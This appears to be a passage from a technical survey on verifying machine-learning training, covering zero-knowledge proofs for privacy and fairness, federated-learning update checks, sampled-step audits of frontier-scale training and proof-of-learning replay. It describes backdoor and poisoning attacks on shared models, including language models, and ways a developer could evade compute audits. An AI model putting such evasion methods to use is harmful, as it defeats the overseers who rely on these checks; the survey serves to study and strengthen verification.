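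Like optimum vicinity, the method can cover only the last layer of a deep network, with the rest frozen.

### Leakage outside the proof

A privacy certificate covers one run on one committed dataset. Suppose the lender trains fifty models on the same loans, each with an ε of 0.55, and releases the most accurate one with its proof. Under the simplest rule, which adds the ε values, releasing all fifty would give a total of 27.5. Releasing one leaks less, but the choice of model depends on the borrowers' records, so the true ε can be higher than the certified 0.55. Methods exist for choosing settings privately, but *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* leaves open whether anyone can verify them efficiently.

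The guarantee also applies to each record rather than each person. If a borrower appears in ten records, her ε can be as high as 5.5, and δ grows too. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out changes made to the data before the commitment, such as mixing information from one record into others.

Confidential-DPproof leaves the privacy budget calculation to public accounting methods, so the proof doesn't show that the budget formula is correct either. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* presents a corrected privacy analysis of the algorithm. A regulator can still redo the calculation without a new proof, because σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps are all public.

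### Fairness in decision trees

There is less reason to prove the training process for fairness than for privacy, because a regulator can measure how a finished model treats two groups. *Confidential-PROFITT* still gives two reasons to certify the training. An audit's result may depend heavily on which test records the auditor picks, and the auditor may need to see the model or its training data.

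Confidential-PROFITT builds a fairness constraint into the algorithm that learns a decision tree, and proves in zero-knowledge that training followed it. A constraint on each split can guarantee a limit on how differently the finished tree treats two groups. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the shares of group A and group B that go left at any split may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Each level of the tree can then add at most 5 points to the difference between the groups, so in a tree with three levels, their refusal rates on the training records differ by at most 15 points. The prover only needs to show how many members of each group reach each node, not that each split was the most accurate one available.

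In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) certified a tree in less than 2 minutes in tests on four datasets, including one on credit-card defaults. They also extended the method to ensembles of trees. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* later proposed a proof that a lender can make once and anyone can check.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a training algorithm for neural networks that mathematically guarantees individual fairness, meaning that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, does not change the decision. The guarantee holds if the starting weights are fair in this sense. With ordinary training, only 25.6% of test cases in a law-school dataset met this standard. The method is not zero-knowledge, but a lender could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that its starting weights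 were fair and that it followed the algorithm.

By contrast, *FairZK* (2025) proves that a finished model is fair. The proof takes 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) also allows any training method, because proving every training step would take too much computation.

A fairness certificate depends on the definition of fairness that the regulator chooses, and the proof cannot show whether that definition is appropriate. Confidential-PROFITT supports demographic parity and equalized odds. For loans, demographic parity requires both groups to have the same approval rate. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Suppose 80% of group A would repay and 50% of group B. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would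 approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

It also does not verify the group labels. If the lender assigned them at random, the two groups would look similar at every large node, and nearly any tree would pass. Even with correct labels, the certificate may not hold for new applicants who differ from those in the training data. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* therefore checks fairness on the applications the lender receives after deployment.

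## Proving the updates of participants in federated learning

In the proofs described so far, one party holds all the training data. But sometimes several parties want to train a model together without pooling their data. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering.

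Banks can use federated learning to train a shared model without sharing their records. A server sends the current model to the banks, called clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own records and sends back an update, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more records, adds the average to the model and starts the next round. Because the records stay with each client, nobody else can see what the client did with them. Peng and colleagues list federated learning as providing no verification on its own.

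### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a lot about the records used to compute it, and attackers have reconstructed training data from gradients. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

Suppose three banks have updates of 3, 5 and −2 for some weight. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts. If banks A and B share 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 25, the server receives

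A: 3 + 40 + 17 = 60

B: 5 − 40 + 25 = −10

C: −2 − 17 − 25 = −44

The sum is 6, the same as 3 + 5 − 2, but the individual values reveal nothing useful. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a large modulus, and the clients hold backup shares of the secrets in case a client drops out.

The masks also hide cheating. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) trained a digit classifier with 30 clients per round. In a single round, one malicious client taught the shared model to read 7 as 1 by multiplying its update by 30 to cancel the averaging. A server that saw each update could reject one that was far too large, but *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encrypting the updates makes such checks difficult.

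Zero-knowledge proofs can restore several kinds of check:

| Statement | Who proves it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The update is small | Client | One client overpowering the rest |
| The update came from correct training on committed data | Client | Invented, reversed or recycled updates |
| The sum is correct | Server | Dropping, duplicating or reweighting updates |

### Proving that an update is small

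The size of an update is usually its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take the update (2, −1, 3) and a limit of 5. The squares add up to 14, which is 11 less than 5² = 25. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so the client can always fill a gap like this:

2² + (−1)² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0² = 25

The client commits to the update and the four extra numbers, and proves that the equation holds. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method.

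The update (4, 4, 0) is too large, since its squares add up to 32. The gap is −7, which is not a sum of squares in ordinary arithmetic. But in the integers modulo 1,009, −7 equals 1,002, which is 31² + 6² + 2² + 1². A dishonest client could use these four numbers to pass the check, so the proof must also limit the size of each number. An honest client never needs a number above 5 here, and seven squares of at most 25 add up to at most 175, which is less than 1,009 and so cannot wrap around.

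RoFL instead gives every entry its own commitment and range proof, and adds a range proof for the sum of the squares. For an update with 262,000 entries, this took 157 seconds on a 16-core cloud machine and 514 seconds on a two-core one. The client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without encryption or proofs. If the limit applies to each entry separately, the server can check a random sample of entries, chosen after the client commits. This cut the time on the 16-core machine from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling doesn't work for the L2 norm, because a single huge entry could make the sum wrap around.

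RoFL and the other systems from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what designers have tried to improve. Ma and colleagues compare how the client's work grows and how many rounds of messages each sum needs:

| System | How it checks the update | Client's work grows with | Message rounds | Can finish despite a cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL (2022) | Clients jointly check secret shares | weights × clients² | 4 | Yes |
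| RoFL (2021) | Range proofs on commitments | weights × log(clients) | 6 | No |
| ACORN-robust (2023) | Norm proofs with pairwise masks | weights × log(clients) | 6 + log(clients) | Yes |
| Armadillo (2025) | Norm proofs, with a committee to decrypt the sum | weights + committee size | 3 | Yes |

RiseFL, from 2024, reduces the work by testing random combinations of the entries, which estimates the norm instead of computing it exactly.

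In Armadillo, a client whose model has about 16,000 weights needs 15 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor and uploads 660 kilobytes. The client spends about half of that time proving that it encrypted its update correctly. At the same rate, a model with a million weights would take about 15 minutes per round. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and say that large language models are out of scope.

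### What a small update can still do

A limit on an update's size does not restrict its direction. The update (−2, 1, −3) is the same size as (2, −1, 3) but undoes its effect. An update of all zeros also satisfies the limit, so a client can skip the training.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, tested how much harm fits within the limits. Their attacker altered an honest gradient so that the model would misclassify an example it had previously got right, while still passing the check. These are the highest success rates across seven attack strengths:

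| Check | LeNet (small image classifier) | BERT (110 million weights) | Qwen3 (0.6 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| RoFL, L2 limit | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| EIFFeL | 89.5% | 32% | 7% |
| RiseFL | 98% | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The test applied the altered gradient directly to the model, without averaging it with gradients from honest participants, so the attack would be weaker in a real round. Su and colleagues also used the test to promote a rival method. Even so, the limits allow targeted changes.

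Lycklama and colleagues did include honest clients, and their results are more favourable. A suitable limit stopped every single-round attack they tried. It also stopped a client that attacked in every round from changing how the model classified ordinary 7s. But when the client targeted a rare kind of input, such as 7s written in the European style, it succeeded about half the time after 75 rounds. Few honest clients had such images, so their updates did little to correct the error.

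Lycklama and colleagues consider this attack unlikely when a server picks a few clients from hundreds of thousands of phones, because the attacker would rarely take part. In a consortium of ten banks, though, every bank may take part in every round, so a dishonest bank would have the access the attack requires.

### Proving the local training

A client can rule out invented updates by proving that it computed its update by running the declared training steps on its committed records. The proof works like the step proofs described earlier, but the starting point is easier to establish because every client starts the round from the shared model, which the server already has. No client can therefore hide earlier training in the starting weights.

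As in central training, the client has to commit to its data beforehand, or it could invent records that produce the update it wants. Su and colleagues therefore have each client commit to its whole sequence of training inputs before the first round.

Few systems prove gradient steps in this setting. *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does so for vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank might have their loan records and a phone company their bills. Each party runs part of the network and proves its own part of the computation.

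Su and colleagues extrapolated ZKSL's published performance figures to an ordinary federated task with five clients and a LeNet model of 61,700 weights. They estimated that proving 5,000 gradients, each from one image, and 1,000 aggregations would take 12,190 seconds, or about 2.4 seconds per gradient. At that rate, a client with 600 images would need 24 minutes to prove one pass over its data. Their own method, which re-runs training inside a secure multiparty computation, was measured on different hardware, so it is hard to compare with ZKSL.

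The system in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025) also covers the forward and backward passes, but its tests used circuits with only 500 to 1,000 variables. Those circuits are too small to show whether the approach would work for a useful network.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) calls its scheme ZKPoT, but the clients prove only how accurate their models are on a public dataset, not how they trained the models.

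In the simplest version of *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a client proves that the updated model's loss on its committed records is below an agreed limit. It also proves how many records it has, so it can't claim a larger dataset to get more weight in the average. *PoCoFL* deliberately leaves the training steps out of the proof. In a simulation with 100 clients, 20 sent a model that always answered "0" during two of the rounds. Rejecting updates that exceeded the loss limit raised the final accuracy from 33.1% to 49.4%.

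Even this simpler proof took 80 seconds on a 32-core server, for a circuit that covered four small images. Proving a rule for personalised models took 640 seconds. In another version of PoCoFL, which used a different kind of proof, a client needed only 2.5 seconds to encrypt an update and prove a norm bound. The loss-rule version also makes each client's update public, so it lacks the privacy of secure aggregation.

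### Bad data passes both checks

A client that trains correctly on mislabelled records can pass both a norm check and a proof of local training. Results from Lycklama and colleagues suggest this gap is serious. When the target was a rare input and updates had a norm limit, attackers who only changed their data were at least about half as effective as attackers who could send any update.

A proof of local training therefore adds limited protection against backdoors if a norm limit is already in place. It is more useful against free-riders, who send old or made-up updates to avoid training, and it gives a regulator evidence that every bank followed the declared method. For a large group of phones, where the main danger is one client having too much influence on the shared model, a norm limit gives most of the benefit for much less computation.

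### Proving the sum

Clients may also distrust the server, which could leave out a competitor's update, count a favoured client's update twice, or send back an unrelated model.

Participants can check the server's total if their commitments can be added together. If the three banks commit to 3, 5 and −2, anyone can combine the commitments into a commitment to 6. The server announces 6 and opens the combined commitment, and the banks reject any other total. Opening it requires the sum of the random values that hide the updates, but not the individual updates. VerifyNet, from 2020, uses a related method based on hashes.

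A zero-knowledge proof can cover more complicated rules. In zkFL, a 2025 system by Wang, Dong and others, the server uses halo2 to prove that it computed the total from the clients' committed updates. Another system called zkFL combines proofs of aggregation with defences against malicious clients. PoCoFL's server proves that it correctly computed the weights, the average and the resulting change to the shared model. For five clients, the proof took 121 seconds to generate and 1.4 seconds to check.

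George and colleagues point out that their proof covers only the updates that the server recorded. A server could ignore a bank's update before recording it, and the proof would still pass. A public log of submissions would expose this. A client could also submit several updates under different names, each within the norm limit. To address this, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests group signatures, which keep clients anonymous but reveal when two submissions come from the same client.

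*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) uses backdoors instead of cryptographic proofs to check the server's sum. In each round, one secretly chosen client hides a small backdoor in its own update and checks whether the new shared model responds to it. A server that drops one of ten clients at random has about a one in ten chance of dropping the client that is checking. This may deter a server that cheats often, but it is much weaker than a proof covering every update.

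### Short runs on weak devices

A central developer may have to link thousands of step proofs into one chain, but a client in federated learning may take only one or a few steps before the server combines the results, and the next round starts from a model that everyone knows. The clients can also make their proofs in parallel. In the LeNet example, five clients would finish the 5,000 gradient proofs in about 40 minutes instead of 3.4 hours.

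This helps the participants, who can check each round as it happens. An outsider who wants to check the final model still needs evidence for every round. At PoCoFL's proof sizes, 1,000 rounds with five clients would produce about 1.3 gigabytes of proofs, which would take nearly three hours to check. Recursion could merge these proofs, but someone would have to do the extra proving.

The harder problem is that clients often have little computing power. A bank can rent a server with 32 cores, but a phone has less memory, a slower connection and limited battery power. Phones also drop out. Ma and colleagues note that if 1% of clients drop out in each round of messages, a protocol with 20 rounds can lose 20% of them before it finishes one sum. Armadillo therefore uses fewer rounds, although each client has to do more work.

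In ZKSL and *ZK-HybridFL*, clients continue training while they prove earlier work. RoFL's server can start the next round before it has checked the proofs from the last one, which made training 39% faster in one test. If a proof then fails, the server must discard the new round and return to the earlier model. Proving in the background helps only if the clients can keep up. If a phone needs ten minutes to prove a round that takes one minute to train, it falls further behind with every round.

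## Committing to the whole run and proving sampled steps

A phone that can't prove its training as fast as it trains could still record every step and prove a few of them later. The same approach could help developers of any size, because hashing a step's results takes far less time than running the step, while proving one fine-tuning step of a large language model takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The developer commits to every step during training. After training, the verifier picks a few steps for the developer to prove.

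VeriLoRA's commitments take minutes to make because its proof system has to open them at random points. A plain hash is enough for unsampled steps. For each sampled step, the proof also has to show that the values it uses match the hash.

### Why the commitment comes first

If the regulator announces before training that it will check steps 17, 4,812 and 9,030 out of 10,000, the lender can run those three honestly and invent the rest. Keeping the choice secret until training ends doesn't help if there is no record of the run. In *VeriML*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that a server asked to prove its 10,000th step could run a single step on any input it liked and prove that one.

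If the lender has committed to the weights after every step, the start and end of step 4,812 are fixed before anyone knows the regulator will ask about it. Each step must begin with the commitment that ended the previous one, and the regulator can check this for the whole run without any proofs. *Training Witnesses* uses a special hash of the optimizer's state for this check.

The inputs to each step must be fixed too. *OVIG* (2026) re-runs sampled stretches of training instead of proving them. Its committed data and training policy determine the mini-batch, random seed and learning rate of every step, so later randomness only selects which stretches to open.

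The regulator also has to treat a missing record as a failed check. Otherwise, whenever the draw picked a step the lender had faked, the lender could blame a broken disk and ask for another draw.

### How many steps to check

Let f be the fraction of steps that are bad. A randomly chosen step is good with probability 1 − f, so s independent choices all miss the bad steps with probability (1 − f)^s. If the proof of a bad step always fails, the chance of catching the lender is

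1 − (1 − f)^s

Choosing s different steps, with no repeats, does slightly better.

If 1% of the steps are bad and the regulator samples 500, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the regulator has a 99.3% chance of catching the lender. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so 500 proofs work as well for a million steps as for 10,000. This case covers cheating in bulk, such as skipping updates to save computing time or slipping undeclared records into many mini-batches.

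A lender could swap in another model's weights with a single false update. If that is the only bad step in a run of a million and the regulator samples 1,000 steps, it has only a 0.1% chance of catching the lender. To reach 99%, it would have to check 990,000 steps. With a sample of 1,000, a fine would deter the lender only if it were more than a thousand times what the lender stood to gain.

The 0.7% chance in the first case that the sample misses every bad step assumes the lender gets only one attempt. If the lender could compute the sample itself as a hash of its commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, it could change a few random bits in the last commitment and hash again until the sample missed every bad step. This would take about 150 tries and no retraining. The sample therefore has to come from the regulator or a public source. *SciCheck* (2026), which also re-runs the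 sampled steps, suggests using the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

### VeriML and zkMLaaS

Zhao and colleagues designed VeriML for a client who pays a cloud company to train a model and wants to check for overcharging. If the company charges for 100,000 steps but runs only 70,000, the client can detect this with a probability above 99% by checking a sample of 14 steps. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, each step took 12 seconds to prove, so proving 14 steps takes under three minutes, while proving all 100,000 would take about two weeks. The company saves only occasional checkpoints and re-runs the steps in between to recover the weights it needs for the proofs.

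VeriML's commitments don't tie the company to one set of weights. Hashing all the weights inside a proof took too much computation, so the company hashes only a weighted sum of them, and it knows the coefficients in advance. With coefficients of 3 and 5, the weights (2, 4) and (7, 1) both give 26, so they also give the same hash. A dishonest company could commit to invented sums, wait for the client to choose a step, and then look for weights that fit the sums before and after that step. For linear regression, this means solving two linear equations with as many unknowns as the model has weights.

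zkMLaaS, a later system, has the same two rounds. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the provider first commits to the intermediate weights from every iteration, and the client then picks a random subset for it to prove. The client or a trusted third party generates the keys for the proofs. In systems of this type, whoever generates the keys can usually forge proofs, so outsiders would have to trust that party.

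### A design for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a system, not yet built, for verifying the pretraining of the largest language models. Its first goal is to enforce limits on computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, and regulators currently rely on developers to report their own totals.

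Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the precision of the numbers, and how the machines exchange data. It stays private, but a public checking program reads it inside the proof and confirms that it matches the hash. This hides the architecture, which most proofs of training reveal. The regulator can't read the specification and object to it, so the regulator has to decide beforehand which properties the developer must prove.

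During training, the GPUs compute a Merkle root for each of six tensors (tables of numbers) in every layer at every step. The tensors are the layer's input and output, the attention queries, keys and values, and the attention output. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, has 126 layers, which makes 756 roots per step. The developer publishes the roots in a hash chain, where each link includes a hash of the previous one.

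The developer makes all these commitments and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore installs a tap, a passive device that hashes the traffic between the machines. For any sampled value that crossed the network, the proof must show that the same value appears in the developer's record and the tap's. A network card with signed firmware could do the same job sooner, but the auditor would have to trust its manufacturer. Neither device can monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine.

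The tap uses SHA-256 because ordinary chips can compute it fast enough to keep up with the cluster's traffic. The GPUs use Poseidon. Checking one path inside a proof takes about 150,000 equations with SHA-256, compared with 1,500 with Poseidon.

In the first-step proof, the auditor picks random records from the dataset after the developer has published the opening hash. The developer runs one full training step on those records from the starting weights and proves that the step followed the specification. The developer cannot prepare the result in advance because it does not know which records the auditor will pick.

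The auditor commits to a secret seed before training and reveals it only after signing the last link of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check, so neither side can adjust the sample to fit the record. For each sampled step, the developer reloads the weights, reruns the step and gives the intermediate values to the checking program.

The program checks a random sample of entries in the step's matrix products instead of repeating the whole step. To check an entry, it opens the row of inputs, the column of weights and the claimed output, then recomputes the entry. It samples because the circuits follow the GPU's floating-point rounding, which rules out ordinary sumcheck. Sampling reduces a full step from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations to 2.6 × 10¹³.

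### Running limits on total compute

The developer can also commit to limits before training. Each step proof carries a counter F of the operations so far:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Spread over 100,000 steps, that is 3.8 × 10²⁰ per step, so a limit of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would stop the run after 105,263 steps.

The program calculates F_step from the specification, so the counter would be too low if the developer secretly ran a larger model or took extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that such cheating is easy to catch. Wider weight matrices produce a Merkle tree of the wrong shape, and extra steps produce more network exchanges than the chain has links. If the developer trains on ten times the declared data, 90% of the steps use undeclared records, and opening the inputs of two random steps has a 99%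 chance of revealing this. If the developer trains on only 10% more data than declared, the same chance of detection takes 49 openings.

These checks don't cover any earlier training that produced the starting weights, because the counter begins at zero whatever those weights are. The proposal leaves proof of the weights' origin to a future upgrade. Without that proof, developers can easily evade a limit on total compute.

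### What the 4,605 samples cover

For most matrix products, the program checks 4,605 random entries. The detection formula applies too, with entries in place of steps. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, less than 10⁻²⁰.

This bound applies to one tensor in a step the auditor has already chosen, and it assumes at least 1% of the entries are wrong. The gradient of a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix has 268 million entries, so 1% is about 2.7 million. A developer who altered only 1,000 of them would have a 1.7% chance of being caught, even if the auditor picked the right step and tensor. Keeping the 10⁻²⁰ bound for errors in 0.1% of the entries would take 46,052 samples.

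The bound doesn't apply to attention outputs either. Each one takes much more work to check, so the cost estimates assume only 500 samples. If 1% of the outputs are wrong, there is a 0.7% chance that the samples include none of them.

The largest uncertainty comes from the steps that the auditor doesn't sample. If 1% of all steps are bad, an auditor who samples 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every bad one. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, the same sample has a 1% chance of catching it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call the guarantee "detection-grade".

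### The estimated overhead

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million, the proposal estimates a total overhead of 2% to 10%:

| Item | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing the tensors | 0.5–1.5% | Assumes faster code than the current version, which adds 1.6–3.3% |
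| Storing the last 100 sets of weights | Under 0.1% | 81 terabytes |
| Proving the sampled steps | About 0.33% | Assumed proving speed, which may be optimistic |

The 0.33% pays for 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs covering one to six layers, and 10 proofs of full steps. If 1% of the steps are bad, the 10 full-step proofs have a 9.6% chance of including one. If the developer altered one layer in each bad step, the 10,000 single-operation proofs would have at most a 55% chance of hitting an altered layer. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget. The 2% to 10% overhead and the 1-in-23,000 chance of a miss therefore come from two different audits.

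The estimate of about $14,000 for a full-step proof also assumes a step of only 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 16 trillion tokens. In a run of 100,000 steps, each step would process more than 150 million tokens, and proving a full step would take far more computation. The auditor could reduce this by also sampling within each batch, but the developer could then also hide errors in the parts that weren't sampled. The hashing estimate is less affected, because hashing and training both grow with the number of tokens.

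If the auditor chose from all 100,000 steps at the end of training, the developer would have to store 81 petabytes of weights, plus the optimizer's state, or recompute them exactly from checkpoints. The auditor could instead sample each stretch of training before the developer deletes its data. *SciCheck* does this at the end of each epoch, so the developer never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already sampled.

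### What remains unsolved

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months if researchers make progress on thirteen open problems. One is to match the bytes sent over the network to the tensors they carry. Another is to make the backward pass of attention exactly repeatable without slowing it down much. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model for each token.

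They consider proving backpropagation the riskiest problem, and write that nobody has done it for a model with a million or more parameters. This is wrong as stated, because zkDL and Kaizen prove backward passes for networks with about 10 million weights, and Liao and colleagues prove the gradients of small adapters in models with up to 13 billion. But these systems use fixed-point numbers, and the other provers that Xia and colleagues measured use either fixed-point numbers or plain integers. The proposal's detailed list of problems makes a narrower claim that is consistent with the published systems, which is that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use.

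Hardware errors could undermine the sampling. A run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. Over 100,000 steps, up to 1% of an honest developer's steps could be affected. When the developer re-runs one of those steps, the results won't match its commitments. An auditor who rejected the run after a single failure would reject many honest developers, while one who tolerated a few failures would give a dishonest developer room to cheat. Telling hardware errors apart from cheating is another open problem.

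Committing and sampling can also work without zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes similar network taps and random samples from committed records, but primarily recommends re-running the sampled work on machines isolated from any network. It lists zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

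## Evidence without a proof: replayed checkpoints and trusted hardware

A regulator that is allowed to see the lender's data and weights can re-run parts of the training, so the lender doesn't have to generate a proof and can train at close to normal speed. Training on trusted hardware also runs at close to normal speed and keeps the data and weights secret, but the regulator has to trust the company that made the processor.

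### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking the work of outside computers that train part of one. The developer saves the weights every k steps and logs which records went into each mini-batch, a hash of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer then encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it.

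The verifier first checks the starting weights. Random starting weights follow a known distribution, so a statistical test can check whether the claimed weights fit it. In experiments with two image classifiers, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one and a single step for the other. A developer would therefore struggle to pass off a trained model as a random start. If the run began from a pre-trained model, that model needs its own proof-of-learning.

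The verifier then picks stretches of training to replay. By default, these are the stretches in each epoch where the weights changed most, because honest updates tend to be small and a faked log is likely to contain a large jump. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a stretch, runs the k steps on the logged mini-batches, and accepts if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

Here W′ is the verifier's result, W is the developer's next checkpoint, and δ is a tolerance.

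### Why replay needs a tolerance

The tolerance is needed because the same training program can produce slightly different weights on different GPUs, or even on the same one, and the differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues measured this by training a small image classifier for 78,000 steps and replaying the run with the same starting weights and mini-batches. They compared the replay error with the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.1% of that distance when they replayed one step at a time and 95.5% when they replayed the whole run. Deterministic software settings reduced the whole-run error to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches and allow a small error in each.

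This allowance rules out a soundness proof like those for a zkPoT. Soundness requires that a false statement almost never passes, but this test accepts slightly false checkpoints by design. Suppose an honest replay takes a weight from 0.500 to 0.420 and the tolerance is 0.001. A dishonest lender can save 0.421 instead. The next replay starts from 0.421, so it doesn't reveal the error, and the lender can add another 0.001. After 100 stretches, the additions total 0.1, yet every check has passed. The cryptographic system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has the same weakness because it also accepts any weight within a tolerance.

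Jia and colleagues argued that faking a training log takes at least as much computation as honest training. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), refuted their scheme's security claims.

### The case for replay

Replay still has practical advantages. The developer can use the same model, training algorithm and floating-point arithmetic as before. It only has to log more than usual, and many developers already save checkpoints. The verifier runs ordinary training code, so nobody has to translate the training into equations over a finite field and risk leaving one out.

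The main choice is how often to save checkpoints. A run of 10,000 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, saved every 100 steps, produces 100 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. A regulator that replays ten of the stretches between checkpoints repeats 10% of the training. Saving once per epoch needs far less storage, but replaying one stretch from every epoch then means repeating the entire run, because each stretch is a whole epoch.

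### Better tolerances and exact replay

Recent designs set the tolerance more carefully or remove it. *SciCheck* divides the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the replayed stretch of training. If the weights move by 2 and the replay ends 0.01 away from the developer's result, the relative error is 0.005. The verifier sets the tolerance by replaying stretches of its own honest run and adding a margin to the largest relative error it finds.

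*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also checks the full distribution of differences rather than a single distance. Suppose 1,000 gradient entries normally differ by 0.0001 each, and a cheating provider shifts one of them by 0.002. The overall distance rises by only 18%, but the largest difference grows 20-fold.

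Tests on ten kinds of GPU set OVIG's limits. None of the attacks tried against it succeeded, even when the provider kept only one checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Auditing added 14.3% to the total computation. With fixed training settings, OVIG wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. If that rate applies to each stretch, an audit of 100 stretches with a 0.5% error rate would reject an honest provider 39% of the time. OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, and it assumes that most members of the auditing committee are honest.

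An auditor that can reproduce the training bit for bit doesn't need to tolerate small numerical differences. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of low-rank fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset, because a replay from the weights alone could diverge from the original run. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains, also relies on exact replay, and its verifiers compare hashes of the weights. An exact check leaves no room for small errors to accumulate in the steps it replays, but the steps it skips remain unchecked.

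*ReplayAudit* also tests a newer version of the rule about large updates. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their reported losses and weight changes are, then takes part of its sample from the top of the list and the rest at random. In runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-weight model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. In a separate test on a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases. When it failed to pick out skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random sampling. The sample sizes came from runs where the researchers knew which steps were false, information a real auditor would not have.

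*Verde* (2025) uses a second trainer instead of sampling. Two parties train the same model, and if their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first diverged. With 10,000 steps and 100 checkpoints, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 100 steps. The trainers re-run only those steps, 1% of the run, saving a checkpoint after each one, and a second comparison finds the exact step. This catches even a single false update, which sampling usually misses, but it requires one of the trainers to be honest and both to do the full training.

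### Replay compared with a zero-knowledge proof

| | Proof-of-learning | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier sees | Checkpoints, settings, and the records used in replayed stretches | Commitments and the training specification |
| What the verifier recomputes | The chosen stretches of training | No training steps, only the checks on the proof |
| Chance of accepting a false run | No proven limit | Negligible, if the proof covers every step |
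| Cost to the developer | Storage and logging | About 1,000 times the training time for low-rank fine-tuning of a large model |
| Cost to the verifier | A share of the original training | 0.1 seconds in Kaizen, for a run of any length |

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, a developer with private data can publish only hashes at first and reveal records when the verifier asks for them. This protects little of the data in a long training run, because a verifier that replays a random tenth of each epoch sees about 27% of the records after three epochs and practically all of them after 200.

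Replay suits a regulator that has the legal power to inspect the lender's files and the computers to re-run part of the training. It doesn't help a rejected applicant, who has neither. Each new verifier also has to repeat the replay or trust someone else's, whereas anyone can check a publicly verifiable proof that the lender makes once.

### How trusted hardware works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program and signs a statement identifying the code that ran. In Intel's TDX, the isolated program is an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server never holds, and detects tampering. The server's operator can switch the virtual machine off but should not be able to read the training data or alter the computation.

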